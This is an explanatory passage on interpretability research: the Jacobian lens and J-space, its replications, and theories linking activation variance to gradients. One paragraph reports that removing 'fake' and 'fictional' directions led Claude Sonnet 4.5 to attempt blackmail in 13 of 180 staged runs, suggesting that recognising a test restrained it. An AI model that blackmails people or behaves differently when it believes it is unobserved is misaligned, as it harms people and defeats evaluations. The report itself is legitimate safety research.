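They find the leading eigenvector of F, the direction in which a step of fixed length changes the predictions most, and run one backward pass from it. In the three-token model at h = (0, 1), F is diagonal with entries 0.424 and 0.244, so the chosen direction is (1, 0). Moving along it raises a's probability and lowers c's. Token b is the model's top prediction, but its probability doesn't change to first order along this direction.

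The second, Temperature Scope, differentiates the length of the final hidden state after normalization. A longer vector in the same direction gives more confident predictions. But in Llama-like models, RMSNorm scales all vectors to the same length before applying the learned gains. If the gains were all equal, every input token would score zero, so the scores depend on how the gains differ between coordinates.

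Fisher and Temperature Scopes beat established gradient methods in 10 of 12 combinations of model and dataset on two benchmarks that test such scores by removing input tokens. These scores show which input tokens matter for a prediction, but not what an intermediate vector represents.

### Building the Jacobian lens

The Jacobian lens, or J-lens, from *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, uses one fixed matrix per layer for all prompts. Gurnee and colleagues build and apply it as follows:

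1. Run the model on a text and compute the Jacobian ∂h(final,t′)/∂h(ℓ,t) from each position t to the same position and every later one.
2. Average these matrices over all pairs of positions with t′ ≥ t, and over 1,000 texts of 128 tokens each. The result is J_ℓ, a square matrix as wide as the residual stream.
3. To read an activation h at layer ℓ, multiply it by J_ℓ, apply the model's final norm and unembedding, and rank the vocabulary by score.

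In symbols, the last step is

lens(h) = softmax(W_U norm(J_ℓ h))

Setting J_ℓ to the identity gives the logit lens.

The one-neuron example shows what the extra matrix does. When the neuron is on, the block's Jacobian has rows (1, 0) and (0.5, 2), and when it is off, the Jacobian is the identity. If the neuron is on in half of all texts, the average has rows (1, 0) and (0.25, 1.5). For the activation (1, 0.8) below the block, the logit lens gives token a a score of 1 and token b a score of 0.8, so it ranks a first. The J-lens gives them 1 and 1.45, so it ranks b first. The real block turns this activation into (1, 2.1), so b also scores higher in the actual output. The J-lens ranks the tokens correctly but underestimates b's score because it uses the neuron's average effect.

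### A J-lens vector is an average gradient

Leaving aside the final norm, token k's score at position t′ is w_k·h(final,t′). The gradient of that score with respect to h(ℓ,t) is the transposed Jacobian times w_k. Because w_k is the same in every text, averaging these gradients gives

v_k = J_ℓᵀ w_k

Token k's J-lens vector, v_k = J_ℓᵀw_k, is the gradient of the token's score with respect to the activation, averaged over texts and over present and future positions. The lens score before the norm, w_k·J_ℓh, equals v_k·h. The J-lens therefore multiplies an activation by a gradient, as many importance methods do, but the gradient comes from texts other than the one being read.

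Averaging over many texts shows what a direction usually does, which can differ from what it does in one prompt. Suppose moving along a "spider" direction raises the score of "eight" by 5, but only in the one text in a thousand that asks about legs, and raises the score of "spider" by 0.5 in one text in ten. The average effects are 0.005 on "eight" and 0.05 on "spider", so the lens labels the direction "spider". The gradient from the prompt about legs alone would have suggested "eight".

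Because the target is a single logit, J-lens vectors change when the same vector is added to every row of W_U. This common shift leaves the model's predictions and the lens's ranking unchanged, but it adds a shared component to all the J-lens vectors, which can change the result of any experiment that edits activations along them.

### What the average leaves out

In the one-neuron example, the average Jacobian matches neither of the two real ones. Ostrow, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens*, found a similar mismatch in four open models, where the averaged matrix had clearly different singular values from the Jacobians of individual texts. They then worked out which directions survive averaging. For a direction v of length one, the length of J_ℓv is the product of three quantities:

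- the average size of v's effect on the final vectors
- how consistent that effect is across later token positions
- how consistent it is across texts.

If a direction pushes the final vector by (1, 0) in one text and by (0, 1) in another, its average effect is (0.5, 0.5), which has length 0.71. If the second push were (−1, 0), the average would be zero, and the J-lens would miss a direction that matters in both texts. The J-lens therefore favours stable information, such as a document's topic, over features whose effect depends on context.

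On new texts, the directions that the averaged matrix amplifies most had larger and more consistent effects than random directions. This confirms that the average generalizes to other texts, but it doesn't show that the directions correspond to concepts.

The theory also explains how a J-lens direction can strongly affect the output while accounting for little of the activations' variance. The Jacobian measures how the output responds to a change along that direction, which does not depend on how much the activations normally vary along it.

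### Swapping concepts

There are more J-lens vectors than dimensions, so together they can usually reconstruct any activation. Gurnee and colleagues therefore define the J-space as the set of vectors that can be made by combining a few J-lens vectors, typically no more than 25, with non-negative weights. An activation's J-space component is the nearest vector in this set, and it accounts for at most about 10% of the variance. They compare the J-space to the "global workspace" in one theory of conscious access in humans, but take no position on whether models have experiences.

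In their first causal test, they asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to think of an item from a category, such as a sport, and then name it. While the model processed the prompt, they replaced the activation's component along the chosen item's J-lens vector with an equal component along another item's vector. The new item was never among the model's ten most likely answers before the swap, but it was among the top five in 88% of trials afterward.

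J-lens vectors are by definition directions that tend to raise a token's score, so some success was likely. A second version of the experiment started from concept vectors obtained without the lens. Gurnee and colleagues computed each vector by recording the activation just before the model answered "Tell me about" a concept and subtracting the average for 100 other concepts. They split each vector into its J-space part, which held 6–7% of the variance, and the remainder, then scaled all the changes to the same size. Swapping the J-space part put the new item in the top five in 59% of trials, compared with 5% when they swapped the remainder.

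### Unspoken steps

Naming an item is close to what the lens measures, so a harder test is whether J-lens vectors also represent steps the model never writes down. To complete "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", a model first has to identify the animal as a spider. "Spider" appeared in the J-lens ranking at intermediate layers. When Gurnee and colleagues swapped the J-lens vector for "spider" with the one for "ant", the answer changed from 8 to 6.

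On 50 two-step questions like this one, such swaps produced the expected new answer in 54% of trials on the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, and in 70% on both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. Swaps of the intermediate concept took effect earlier in the network than swaps of the answer, by about 17% of the network's depth. This suggests that the model uses the concept to compute the answer, and that the "ant" vector didn't work only because it already contained some of the answer, "6".

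They also split concept vectors for the intermediate steps, this time on 90 questions. The table compares the results with those of the naming test.

| What they swapped | Naming test: new item in top five | Two-step questions: new answer ranked first |
|---|---|---|
| J-lens vectors | 88% | 60% |
| J-space part of concept vector | 59% | 61% |
| Rest of concept vector | 5% | 28% |
| Rest, with J-space values held fixed | 0% | 6% |

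The rest of the vector has a clear effect on two-step questions, but holding the concept's J-space values at their original level mostly removes that effect. Gurnee and colleagues conclude that the effect passes through the J-space. But holding those values fixed also keeps the original concept active, so a smaller direct effect might remain without changing the top answer.

The same swap, replacing "France" with "China", changed the model's answers to questions about the country's capital, language and continent. But across 192 trials with countries, months, animals and number words, the expected answer ranked first in only 76, or 101 when the swap was made at double strength. Swaps worked best for countries, whose J-lens vectors were more active before the swap, and worst for number words.

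Some tasks did not depend on the J-space. When Gurnee and colleagues replaced "Spanish" with "French" in the J-space while the model processed a Spanish passage, it named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez as an author in the passage's language. But it still continued the passage in fluent Spanish. A word can therefore appear in the J-lens ranking without contributing to the current task.

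### Removing the J-space

To test the J-space as a whole, Gurnee and colleagues removed the ten most active J-lens directions at every position over a range of layers. They left in place any directions for the model's ten most likely next words, so that the removal would not simply block the model's answer. When they did this over the widest range, accuracy on two-step questions fell almost to zero. Performance on multiple-choice questions, sentiment classification and finding answers in a text barely changed. Performance on translation, summarisation, analogies and sonnet writing fell well below that of an unmodified Haiku 4.5.

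The model's performance on school-level maths problems fell less when it wrote out its reasoning than when it answered directly. This fits the idea that the J-space holds intermediate results, because writing out the steps reduces the model's need to store those results internally.

The exemption may explain part of the contrast between tasks. It protects a one-word answer the model is about to give, but not an intermediate concept or a word planned for later in a sentence. Accuracy would then hold up better on tasks with short, direct answers, whether or not those tasks use a different mechanism. The swap experiments provide more specific evidence because they test for a particular wrong answer instead of a general loss of accuracy.

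### Comparing lenses

The tuned lens is the other common correction to the logit lens. It learns a linear map and a constant for each layer, trained to match the model's final predictions. On one prompt where the model had to identify Mars to reach the answer "red", the J-lens showed "color", "Mars" and "red" in turn. The logit lens showed "Mars" and "red" in upper layers but only meaningless fragments below 58% of the network's depth. The tuned lens showed "red" from 38% onwards. Its training rewards predicting the eventual answer, even from a hidden state that doesn't contain that answer yet.

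Gurnee and colleagues compared the three lenses on six sets of prompts with known intermediate concepts. The J-lens ranked these concepts higher than the other two lenses did on all six sets. It beat the logit lens only slightly on two-step questions and word associations, but clearly on multilingual prompts, arithmetic, poetry and typos. It was the worst of the three at matching the model's next-token predictions, which they attribute to its purpose.

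*J-Space* (2026) gives a small public example of the same difference, applying both lenses to the open model Gemma 3 4B with the prompt "FACT: the animal that spins webs has". The J-lens's top word was "Spiders" in layers 22–24 of 34, while the logit lens showed spider-related words only after layer 26.

One variant of the J-lens uses only the effect on the current position, another uses only the effect on later positions, and a third keeps attention patterns fixed in the backward pass. Gurnee and colleagues report broadly similar results for all of them, though fixing attention sometimes gave vectors with larger causal effects. But an outside researcher whom Anthropic invited to review the work sees only a slight improvement over the logit lens in the current-position variant, and so attributes most of the J-lens's advantage to including later positions.

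The number of texts matters less. With only ten, the J-lens did better than the other two lenses, and using 1,000 brought modest further gains. Needing so few texts makes the method more practical for large models.

### Missing words and noisy layers

The J-lens can name only concepts that have a single token. "Prompt injection" appears as "prompt" and "injection", and the reader has to connect them. A list containing "spider", "legs" and "eight" also doesn't show how these concepts relate to each other. Gurnee and colleagues tried extending the lens to phrases, but they suspect the extension can be improved.

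In roughly the first third of the layers, the rankings are mostly uninterpretable. Either those layers hold nothing the model could put into words, or they hold something that the averaged Jacobian is too crude to find. Some rankings at later layers also make no sense to a human reader, and Gurnee and colleagues did not measure how often this happens.

The invited reviewer found the experiments on unspoken steps convincing, but considers the lens better for suggesting hypotheses than for confirming them. The reviewer is more cautious about experiments in which the model writes long answers after losing certain J-lens directions. In one, Gurnee and colleagues removed directions for words like "fake" and "fictional" while Sonnet 4.5 faced a staged opportunity for blackmail. The model attempted blackmail in 13 of 180 runs, compared with none before. They conclude that recognising the test had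 helped restrain the model. But removing those directions also makes the words harder to write, and a model may reason differently simply because it can't write that a scenario looks fake.

### Does the lens work on small models?

The reviewer's team reproduced several of the main results on the open model Qwen 3.6 27B, using only 25 texts to build the lens. They noticed Chinese tokens meaning "what does this mean" in the rankings for ambiguous sentences. Subtracting these tokens' directions made the model worse at working out the context. These results are preliminary, but they suggest that the lens can identify more complex concepts when the vocabulary has single tokens with more complex meanings.

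A separate replication on GPT-2 found the opposite. It tested how highly each lens ranked the model's own top next token on 60 new prompts. The J-lens ranked that token lower than the logit lens did at all 11 layers tested in GPT-2 small and at 22 of 23 in GPT-2 medium. At the remaining layer, their ranks differed by only one place. In the early layers of GPT-2 small, the J-lens typically ranked the token in the thousands, while the logit lens ranked it in the top 43.

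That test measures next-token prediction, and Gurnee and colleagues also found the J-lens worst at this, so the result doesn't contradict their claim about intermediate concepts. For the spider prompt, a lens that ranks "spider" first and "8" low is working as intended but would fail this test.

The replication's second test is harder to dismiss because it scored the tokens one to five places further on, which should suit a lens built from effects on future positions. The J-lens gave those tokens much lower probabilities than the logit lens did, and in GPT-2 medium the gap was larger for more distant tokens. This counts against describing the lens simply as a forecast of the next few words. But most tokens in ordinary text are common words and punctuation, and a lens can score well by favouring them. Neither test included prompts with a known unspoken concept, so it is still unknown whether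 the lens can reveal such concepts in GPT-2.

The replication also found that the first tokens of a text can distort the average. Leaving out the first 32 positions when building the lens improved the average early-layer rank in GPT-2 small from 8,320 to 408. This is plausible because attention sinks have very large activations and large gradients. The logit lens still performed much better.

### Comparing J-lens vectors across models

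Murphy and Brostow (2026), in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space*, tested whether 45 open language, vision and multimodal models arrange their J-lens vectors alike. There would be little reason to expect this if the vectors reflected only the quirks of each network. Vectors from models with different widths and coordinates can't be compared directly, so Murphy and Brostow measured the angles between words' vectors within each model and compared those patterns across models. Their similarity score is 1 when the patterns match and about 0 when they are unrelated.

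For 1,456 words in 23 language models from five families, the score between models from different families averaged 0.78 in late layers. The unembedding vectors alone scored 0.64, so part of the agreement is already present in the output matrix. When Murphy and Brostow randomised the layers but kept the trained output matrix, the score was 0.57, so the trained layers make the models more alike. Ordinary activations scored 0.76, so the agreement isn't specific to gradients.

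They then fitted a rotation from one model's J-lens vectors to another's on one set of words and applied it to different words. Adding a rotated vector to the second model's activations changed the probabilities of other words in much the same pattern as adding that model's own vector. In late layers, the correlation between the two patterns was 0.72, compared with 0.78 for the best linear map.

The method also worked between text and images. Murphy and Brostow gave Qwen3-VL-2B, a model that answers questions about images, two dog photos side by side. They took the difference between the "elephant" and "dog" vectors in a text-only model, rotated it, and added it to Qwen3-VL-2B's activations for one photo. Qwen3-VL-2B then identified an elephant in that photo and still identified a dog in the other. Over many such tests, it named the new object in the altered half 92% of the time, compared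 with 0.05% without the change.

Qwen3-VL had learned from images paired with text, so Murphy and Brostow also tested image classifiers trained without any text. Rotated vectors from language models still raised the score of the matching class, but only 23% as much as the classifier's own vector did. Two-thirds of the increase was shared with related classes, so much of what transferred was a broad category rather than the specific object.

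## Do representations come to match their gradients?

An activation gradient describes one vector on one text. Gradient statistics over many texts show which directions the loss usually depends on, and researchers can compare these with the directions in which activations usually vary. Several theories predict that training makes these two sets of directions match. If they are right, a researcher could find the important directions in a layer from its activations, without a backward pass.

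### Variance, sensitivity and weights

Take a linear layer h_out = W h_in, with loss gradients g_out at its output and g_in = Wᵀ g_out at its input. Three kinds of matrix describe it:

- The activation covariance H is the average of h hᵀ after subtracting the mean activation. For a direction v of length one, vᵀHv is the variance of the activations along v.
- The gradient covariance G is the average of g gᵀ. The number vᵀGv is the average of (g·v)², so it measures how strongly the loss responds to small changes along v. Squaring keeps gradients of opposite sign from cancelling.
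- The weight product Z is WᵀW on the input side and WWᵀ on the output side. On the input side, vᵀZv is the squared length of Wv, the layer's response to v.

Suppose a small network has to map two uncorrelated inputs, x₁ and x₂, each with variance 1, to the outputs 4x₁ and x₂. Its hidden activations are h₁ = a₁x₁ and h₂ = a₂x₂, which the next layer multiplies by b₁ and b₂ respectively. Any weights with a₁b₁ = 4 and a₂b₂ = 1 give the same outputs and loss. The table shows three choices of weights, assuming the loss gradients at the two outputs are uncorrelated and each have a mean square of 1.

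| First weights a | Second weights b | Variance of h₁, h₂ | Mean squared gradient | Sum of squared weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 1 | 2, 1 | 4, 1 | 4, 1 | 10 |
| 1, 1 | 4, 1 | 1, 1 | 16, 1 | 19 |
| 0.5, 1 | 8, 1 | 0.25, 1 | 64, 1 | 66.25 |

In the top row, H and G match, meaning that the activations vary most where the loss is most sensitive. In the bottom row, the ranking is reversed. The function a network computes therefore doesn't determine whether H and G match, but training may. Weight decay, which shrinks all weights slightly at every step, favours the top row because that row has the smallest sum of squared weights. *On the Neural Feature Ansatz for Deep Neural Networks* (Tansley, Massart and Cartis, 2025) uses a known result that weight decay drives neighbouring linear layers towards this kind of balance exponentially fast.

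### The canonical representation hypothesis

Ziyin, Chuang and colleagues (2024), in *Formation of Representations in Neural Networks*, propose that after training, most hidden layers satisfy

H_in ∝ G_in ∝ Z_in

H_out ∝ G_out ∝ Z_out

where ∝ means "is proportional to". Each line contains three pairwise relations, which makes six in total. For the second layer in the top row of the table, the input side satisfies all three, with a ratio of 4 to 1 in every matrix. The output side satisfies none: the variances have a ratio of 16 to 1, the weight products 4 to 1 and the gradients 1 to 1.

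The argument for the hypothesis follows a single training step. With learning rate η and weight decay γ, a step of gradient descent on one example changes the layer's output on that example by

Δh_out = −η‖h_in‖² g_out − ηγ h_out

The first term is the shift in activations from an update to an output matrix. Gradients differ between examples, so these shifts add variance to the activations where gradients are large. The second term, weight decay, shrinks the activations in every direction. Once the covariances stop changing, the added variance, the shrinkage and the systematic part of learning must balance. Ziyin and colleagues combine this balance with similar conditions on the gradients and weights to derive all six relations.

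The proof assumes that all activations entering the layer have about the same length, and that all gradients at its output do too. A normalization layer makes the first assumption reasonable. The second fits language models poorly, because the loss gradient almost vanishes on confident predictions.

The proof also requires that W, WWᵀ and WᵀW all stop changing on average. Together, these conditions force every update to be zero, which rules out noise. With one example per step, g_out h_inᵀ would have to equal −γW on every example, which is possible only if W has rank one. Ziyin and colleagues acknowledge that the conditions conflict and give this as a primary reason for alignment to fail, especially in early layers. Support for the hypothesis in real networks therefore has to come from experiments.

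Perfect alignment would also make variance useless for ranking the directions a layer uses. If H_in ∝ Z_in, then H_out = W H_in Wᵀ is proportional to Z_out². H_out can also be proportional to Z_out only if all the nonzero eigenvalues of Z_out are equal. A layer that satisfied all six relations would therefore have equal variance in every direction it uses and none in the others, so variance could only distinguish used directions from unused ones.

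### Power laws when alignment breaks

If only one relation holds on each side of a layer, the remaining relations usually become power laws. For example, H_in ∝ Z_in and G_out ∝ Z_out together give H_out ∝ G_out². Replacing the first relation with H_in ∝ G_in gives H_out ∝ G_out³. With an exponent of 3, a direction with twice the mean squared gradient has eight times the variance. Variance then ranks directions in the same order as mean squared gradient but exaggerates the differences between them.

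Other combinations give negative exponents, so the loss is least sensitive to the directions with the most variance. Ziyin and colleagues find this pattern in ordinary linear regression. Measuring an input in units ten times smaller makes its values ten times larger and its fitted weight ten times smaller. The input's variance rises by a factor of 100, and its mean squared gradient falls by the same factor.

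### Tests on trained networks

Ziyin and colleagues compare two matrices by computing the correlation between their entries. In ResNet-18, an image classifier with 11 million parameters, all six relations scored above 0.7 in the last two layers from early in training. But in the output layer, both H and G became nearly proportional to the identity matrix. Any two matrices proportional to the identity correlate perfectly, so a high score there gives little information about which directions matter more.

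In fully connected networks, stronger weight decay always improved alignment. With weak weight decay, the theory predicts that the strongest relations are H_out ∝ Z_out and G_in ∝ Z_in, and the experimental results matched this prediction. Neither relation connects activations to gradients on the same side of the layer, so the theory gives little reason to infer gradient sizes from activation variance when weight decay is weak.

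The language-model test used a six-layer transformer with 100 million parameters, trained on OpenWebText, a collection of web pages. Ziyin and colleagues compared H and G at the output of each head, with eight heads per layer. The match was closer than for any of three baselines: random matrices of similar rank (which scored about 0.14), the activation covariances of different heads in the same layer, and each head's own covariance at the start of training. The eigenvalues of H followed a power law in those of G, with an exponent of about 3 in the first layer, 2 in the second and 1 in all later layers, which is within the range the theory allows.

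The exponents are weaker evidence than the matrix correlations, because eigenvalues don't contain directional information. If one set of eigenvalues falls off with rank r as 1/r³ and the other as 1/r, pairing them by rank gives an exponent of 3 even if the two matrices' eigenvectors are unrelated.

Ziyin and colleagues also scaled every activation and gradient to length one and subtracted the means, because this gave the strongest alignment in pilot experiments. They suspect that rare outliers otherwise disturb the balance. Leaving the means in gave similar but more variable results.

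After the scaling, G no longer depends on the size of each token's gradient. Suppose a hard token has the gradient (1, 0) and an easy one has (0, 0.01). In the ordinary gradient covariance, the first direction counts 10,000 times as much as the second. After scaling, they count equally. The transformer result therefore shows that activations and gradients tend to point along similar axes, but not that activations vary most where the loss is most sensitive. It also covers only the outputs of single heads in a small model, not the residual stream.

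### The neural feature ansatz

An older hypothesis, the deep neural feature ansatz, concerns weights instead of activations. *Mechanism of feature learning in deep fully connected networks and kernel machines* (Radhakrishnan, Beaglehole and colleagues, 2022) proposes that training makes WᵀW, where W is a layer's weight matrix, proportional to the average gradient outer product. This is the average of g gᵀ, where g is the gradient of the network's output, not its loss, with respect to the layer's input. In fully connected networks with five hidden layers, trained on 121 classification tasks, the two matrices had a median correlation above 0.85.

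The matrices can show what a network relies on. For a network trained to detect lipstick in photos, both matrices highlighted the eyes. Replacing the eyes in all test photos lowered accuracy by 27.2%, while replacing the lips lowered it by only 3.7%.

Part of the correlation is automatic, because g_in = Wᵀ g_out. If the gradients at the layer's output are spread evenly over all directions, the average outer product of the gradients at its input is proportional to WᵀW for any W, trained or not. *Feature learning as alignment* (Beaglehole, Mitliagkas and Agarwala, 2024) shows that the rest depends on whether W's output directions align with features built from derivatives at the layer's output. It attributes that alignment to the weight changes made by gradient descent.

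WᵀW is often proportional to a power of the average gradient outer product. Tansley and colleagues prove that in a balanced linear network with L layers, the first layer's WᵀW equals the average gradient outer product to the power 1/L. In the top row of the table, the first layer's WᵀW has a ratio of 4 to 1, while the squared gradients of the outputs with respect to the inputs have a ratio of 16 to 1, so the exponent there is 1/2.

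For nonlinear networks, there may be no suitable exponent. For example, a two-neuron ReLU network that computes max(x₁, 0) + max(x₂, 0) has WᵀW equal to the identity. If the inputs are evenly spread, each neuron is active on half of them and both are active on a quarter, so the average gradient outer product has diagonal entries of ½ and off-diagonal entries of ¼. No positive power of that matrix is proportional to the identity.

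Ziyin and colleagues raise the more basic objection that the ansatz changes when someone redefines the model and the loss in a trivial way. If the model multiplies one output by ten and the loss first divides it by ten, the hidden weights and their updates stay the same. But that output contributes 100 times as much to the average gradient outer product, so the ansatz can't hold for both versions. Single-logit gradients have a similar weakness when all logits shift by the same amount. The proposed correction is to use loss gradients, which gives WᵀW ∝ G_in, one of the six relations in the canonical representation hypothesis.

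An exact relation is also available at the end of training. Boix-Adsera, Mallinar and colleagues (2025), in *The Features at Convergence Theorem*, start from the condition that the weight gradient and weight decay cancel. Multiplying by Wᵀ gives

WᵀW = −(1/γ) · average of g_in h_inᵀ

This formula combines each gradient with the activation from the same example. In five-layer image classifiers trained to convergence, it generally matched the weights better than the ansatz or its correction did. But its correlation with the weights was low for most of training, so it is less helpful for models whose training stops before convergence.

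Boix-Adsera and colleagues also built a case where the original ansatz nearly fails. The target was 0.02·x₁x₂ + x₃x₄, and almost every training example was (1, 1, 0, 0). On that example the output depends, to first order, only on x₁ and x₂, so they dominate the average gradient. But fitting the rare remaining examples requires larger weights for x₃ and x₄. The cosine similarity between the average gradient outer product and WᵀW was below 0.068, compared with 0.994 for the exact formula. Activation variance has the same weakness, because a direction that matters only for rare texts adds little to any average.

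### How the first gradients build token associations

These theories mostly describe trained networks. *How Do Transformers Learn to Associate Tokens* (Im, Oh and colleagues, 2026) instead derives how the first gradients change a transformer's weights. The model has attention, relative positions and residual connections, but no MLPs or normalization. Each token starts as a one-hot vector, so the residual stream is as wide as the vocabulary. All weights start at or near zero, and training uses full-batch gradient descent.

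With zero weights, the model gives every token the same probability, and the first update changes only the output matrix. It adds a multiple of the bigram matrix B, whose entry for tokens i and j is

B_ij = P(i)·(P(j follows i) − 1/V)

where V is the vocabulary size. If "red" makes up 1% of a text with 3,000 word types and "ball" follows it 10% of the time, the entry is about 0.001. The value matrices get no update yet, because their gradient has to pass through an output matrix that is still zero.

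On the second step, the gradient reaches the residual stream and trains the value matrices. Their leading term combines B with a context matrix, which records the tokens that tend to appear anywhere earlier in the text. Representations match their gradients by construction in this early phase because the value matrices started near zero, so attention's output consists almost entirely of negative activation gradients, weighted by context.

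The attention scores change only after the value matrices do, and their leading term also involves BᵀB, which links tokens that tend to follow the same words and may therefore be interchangeable. After s steps, the output matrix has grown roughly as sη, the value matrices as (sη)² and the attention matrices as (sη)⁴.

The three kinds of statistics gave sensible associations in TinyStories, a set of simple children's stories. The bigram matrix linked "red" to "truck", the interchangeability matrix linked "happy" to "sad", and the context matrix linked "fish" to "pond".

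Im and colleagues then trained a three-layer model of this kind on 200-token sequences from the stories. At a learning rate of 0.005, their theorem guarantees the approximation for only about five steps, but the learned weights still had a cosine similarity above 0.998 with the predicted ones after 100 epochs, or about 3,200 steps. At ten times that learning rate, the similarity was at least 0.9 after 30 epochs and above 0.7 after 100. The formulas therefore approximated the weights well for far longer than the theorem guarantees. Over the 100 epochs at the higher rate, the loss fell from 8.00 to 5.35, which still means poor predictions.

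Removing the predicted component from one matrix at a time in the second model had very different effects:

| Component removed from | Loss |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 5.35 |
| One layer's attention matrix | 5.35 to 5.36 |
| One layer's value matrix | 6.19 to 6.53 |
| Output matrix | 8.29 |

Without its leading term, the output matrix gives a loss above 8.01, the loss from uniform guessing. The attention matrices also match their formula, but removing the matching part barely changes the loss. This fits the theory, in which attention changes most slowly, and shows that a component can match its formula before it has much effect on the model's predictions.

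Im and colleagues also compared the formulas with Pythia-1.4B, which has MLPs and a normal residual stream. They ran single tokens through each layer and compared the similarities between the resulting vectors with those the formulas predicted from 100,000 web texts. Early in training, the similarities agreed strongly with the predictions at every layer, and the attention weights did so in every layer but the first. The agreement then declined, starting with the earlier layers, as the model learned more than fixed associations.

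### Can variance stand in for importance?

Even if H and G matched perfectly, a text's gradient need not resemble its own activation. At the final residual vector, the normalization layer makes the gradient perpendicular to the activation, yet H and G can still be identical. Suppose four tokens have activations (1, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1), and each token's gradient is its activation turned by 90 degrees. The gradients are then the same four vectors as the activations, so H and G are equal. Because H and G describe a whole collection of texts, a match between them can't replace the gradient on any one text.

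In larger models, a few extreme directions often dominate the variance. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports that a single direction holds 93–94% of the activation variance at layers 3 and 12 of Pythia-1.4B. This direction mainly made stable features harder to find. When it bypassed the sparse autoencoder, the share of the top 50 features that recurred across training runs rose from 14% to 68% at layer 3 and from 8% to 92% at layer 12.

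*Variance Is Not Importance* (2026) found a similar concentration in GPT-2, where two of 768 dimensions hold 90% of the variance after block 3. Keeping only high-variance directions ruined the model's predictions. In Mistral, the 128 directions with the most variance overlapped by 4% with the 128 that best predicted the last block's output. Two random sets of that size would overlap by about 3% in 4,096 dimensions, the width of Mistral 7B.

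Variance is still informative, however. *From Stories to Features* (2026) tested about 1,000 directions per block in Qwen3-8B and found that MLPs preserved or amplified small changes more along directions with higher variance. At block 22, they shrank changes along random directions about four times as strongly as changes along concept vectors and the main axes of variation. By contrast, *Geometric and Behavioral Stratification in Transformer Residual Streams* (2026) found that the direction of the predicted token lies 73 to 82 degrees from the main axes of variation at the final layer. It argues that this separation keeps high-variance information from disturbing the choice of token.

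These four measurements test the alignment hypothesis only indirectly, because none of them is a gradient covariance. They still give good reason not to rank residual-stream directions by variance alone. Variance may be a reasonable first guess for ranking directions within the centred and rescaled output of a single head.

*Variance Is Not Importance* proposes multiplying variance by sensitivity, measured as the mean squared gradient, rather than using variance alone. In the table of three equivalent networks, variance ranks the two hidden activations differently in each network, and their mean squared gradients have ratios of 4, 16 and 64 to 1. The product of the two measures has a ratio of 16 to 1 in every row, because any rescaling that enlarges an activation shrinks its gradient by the same factor.
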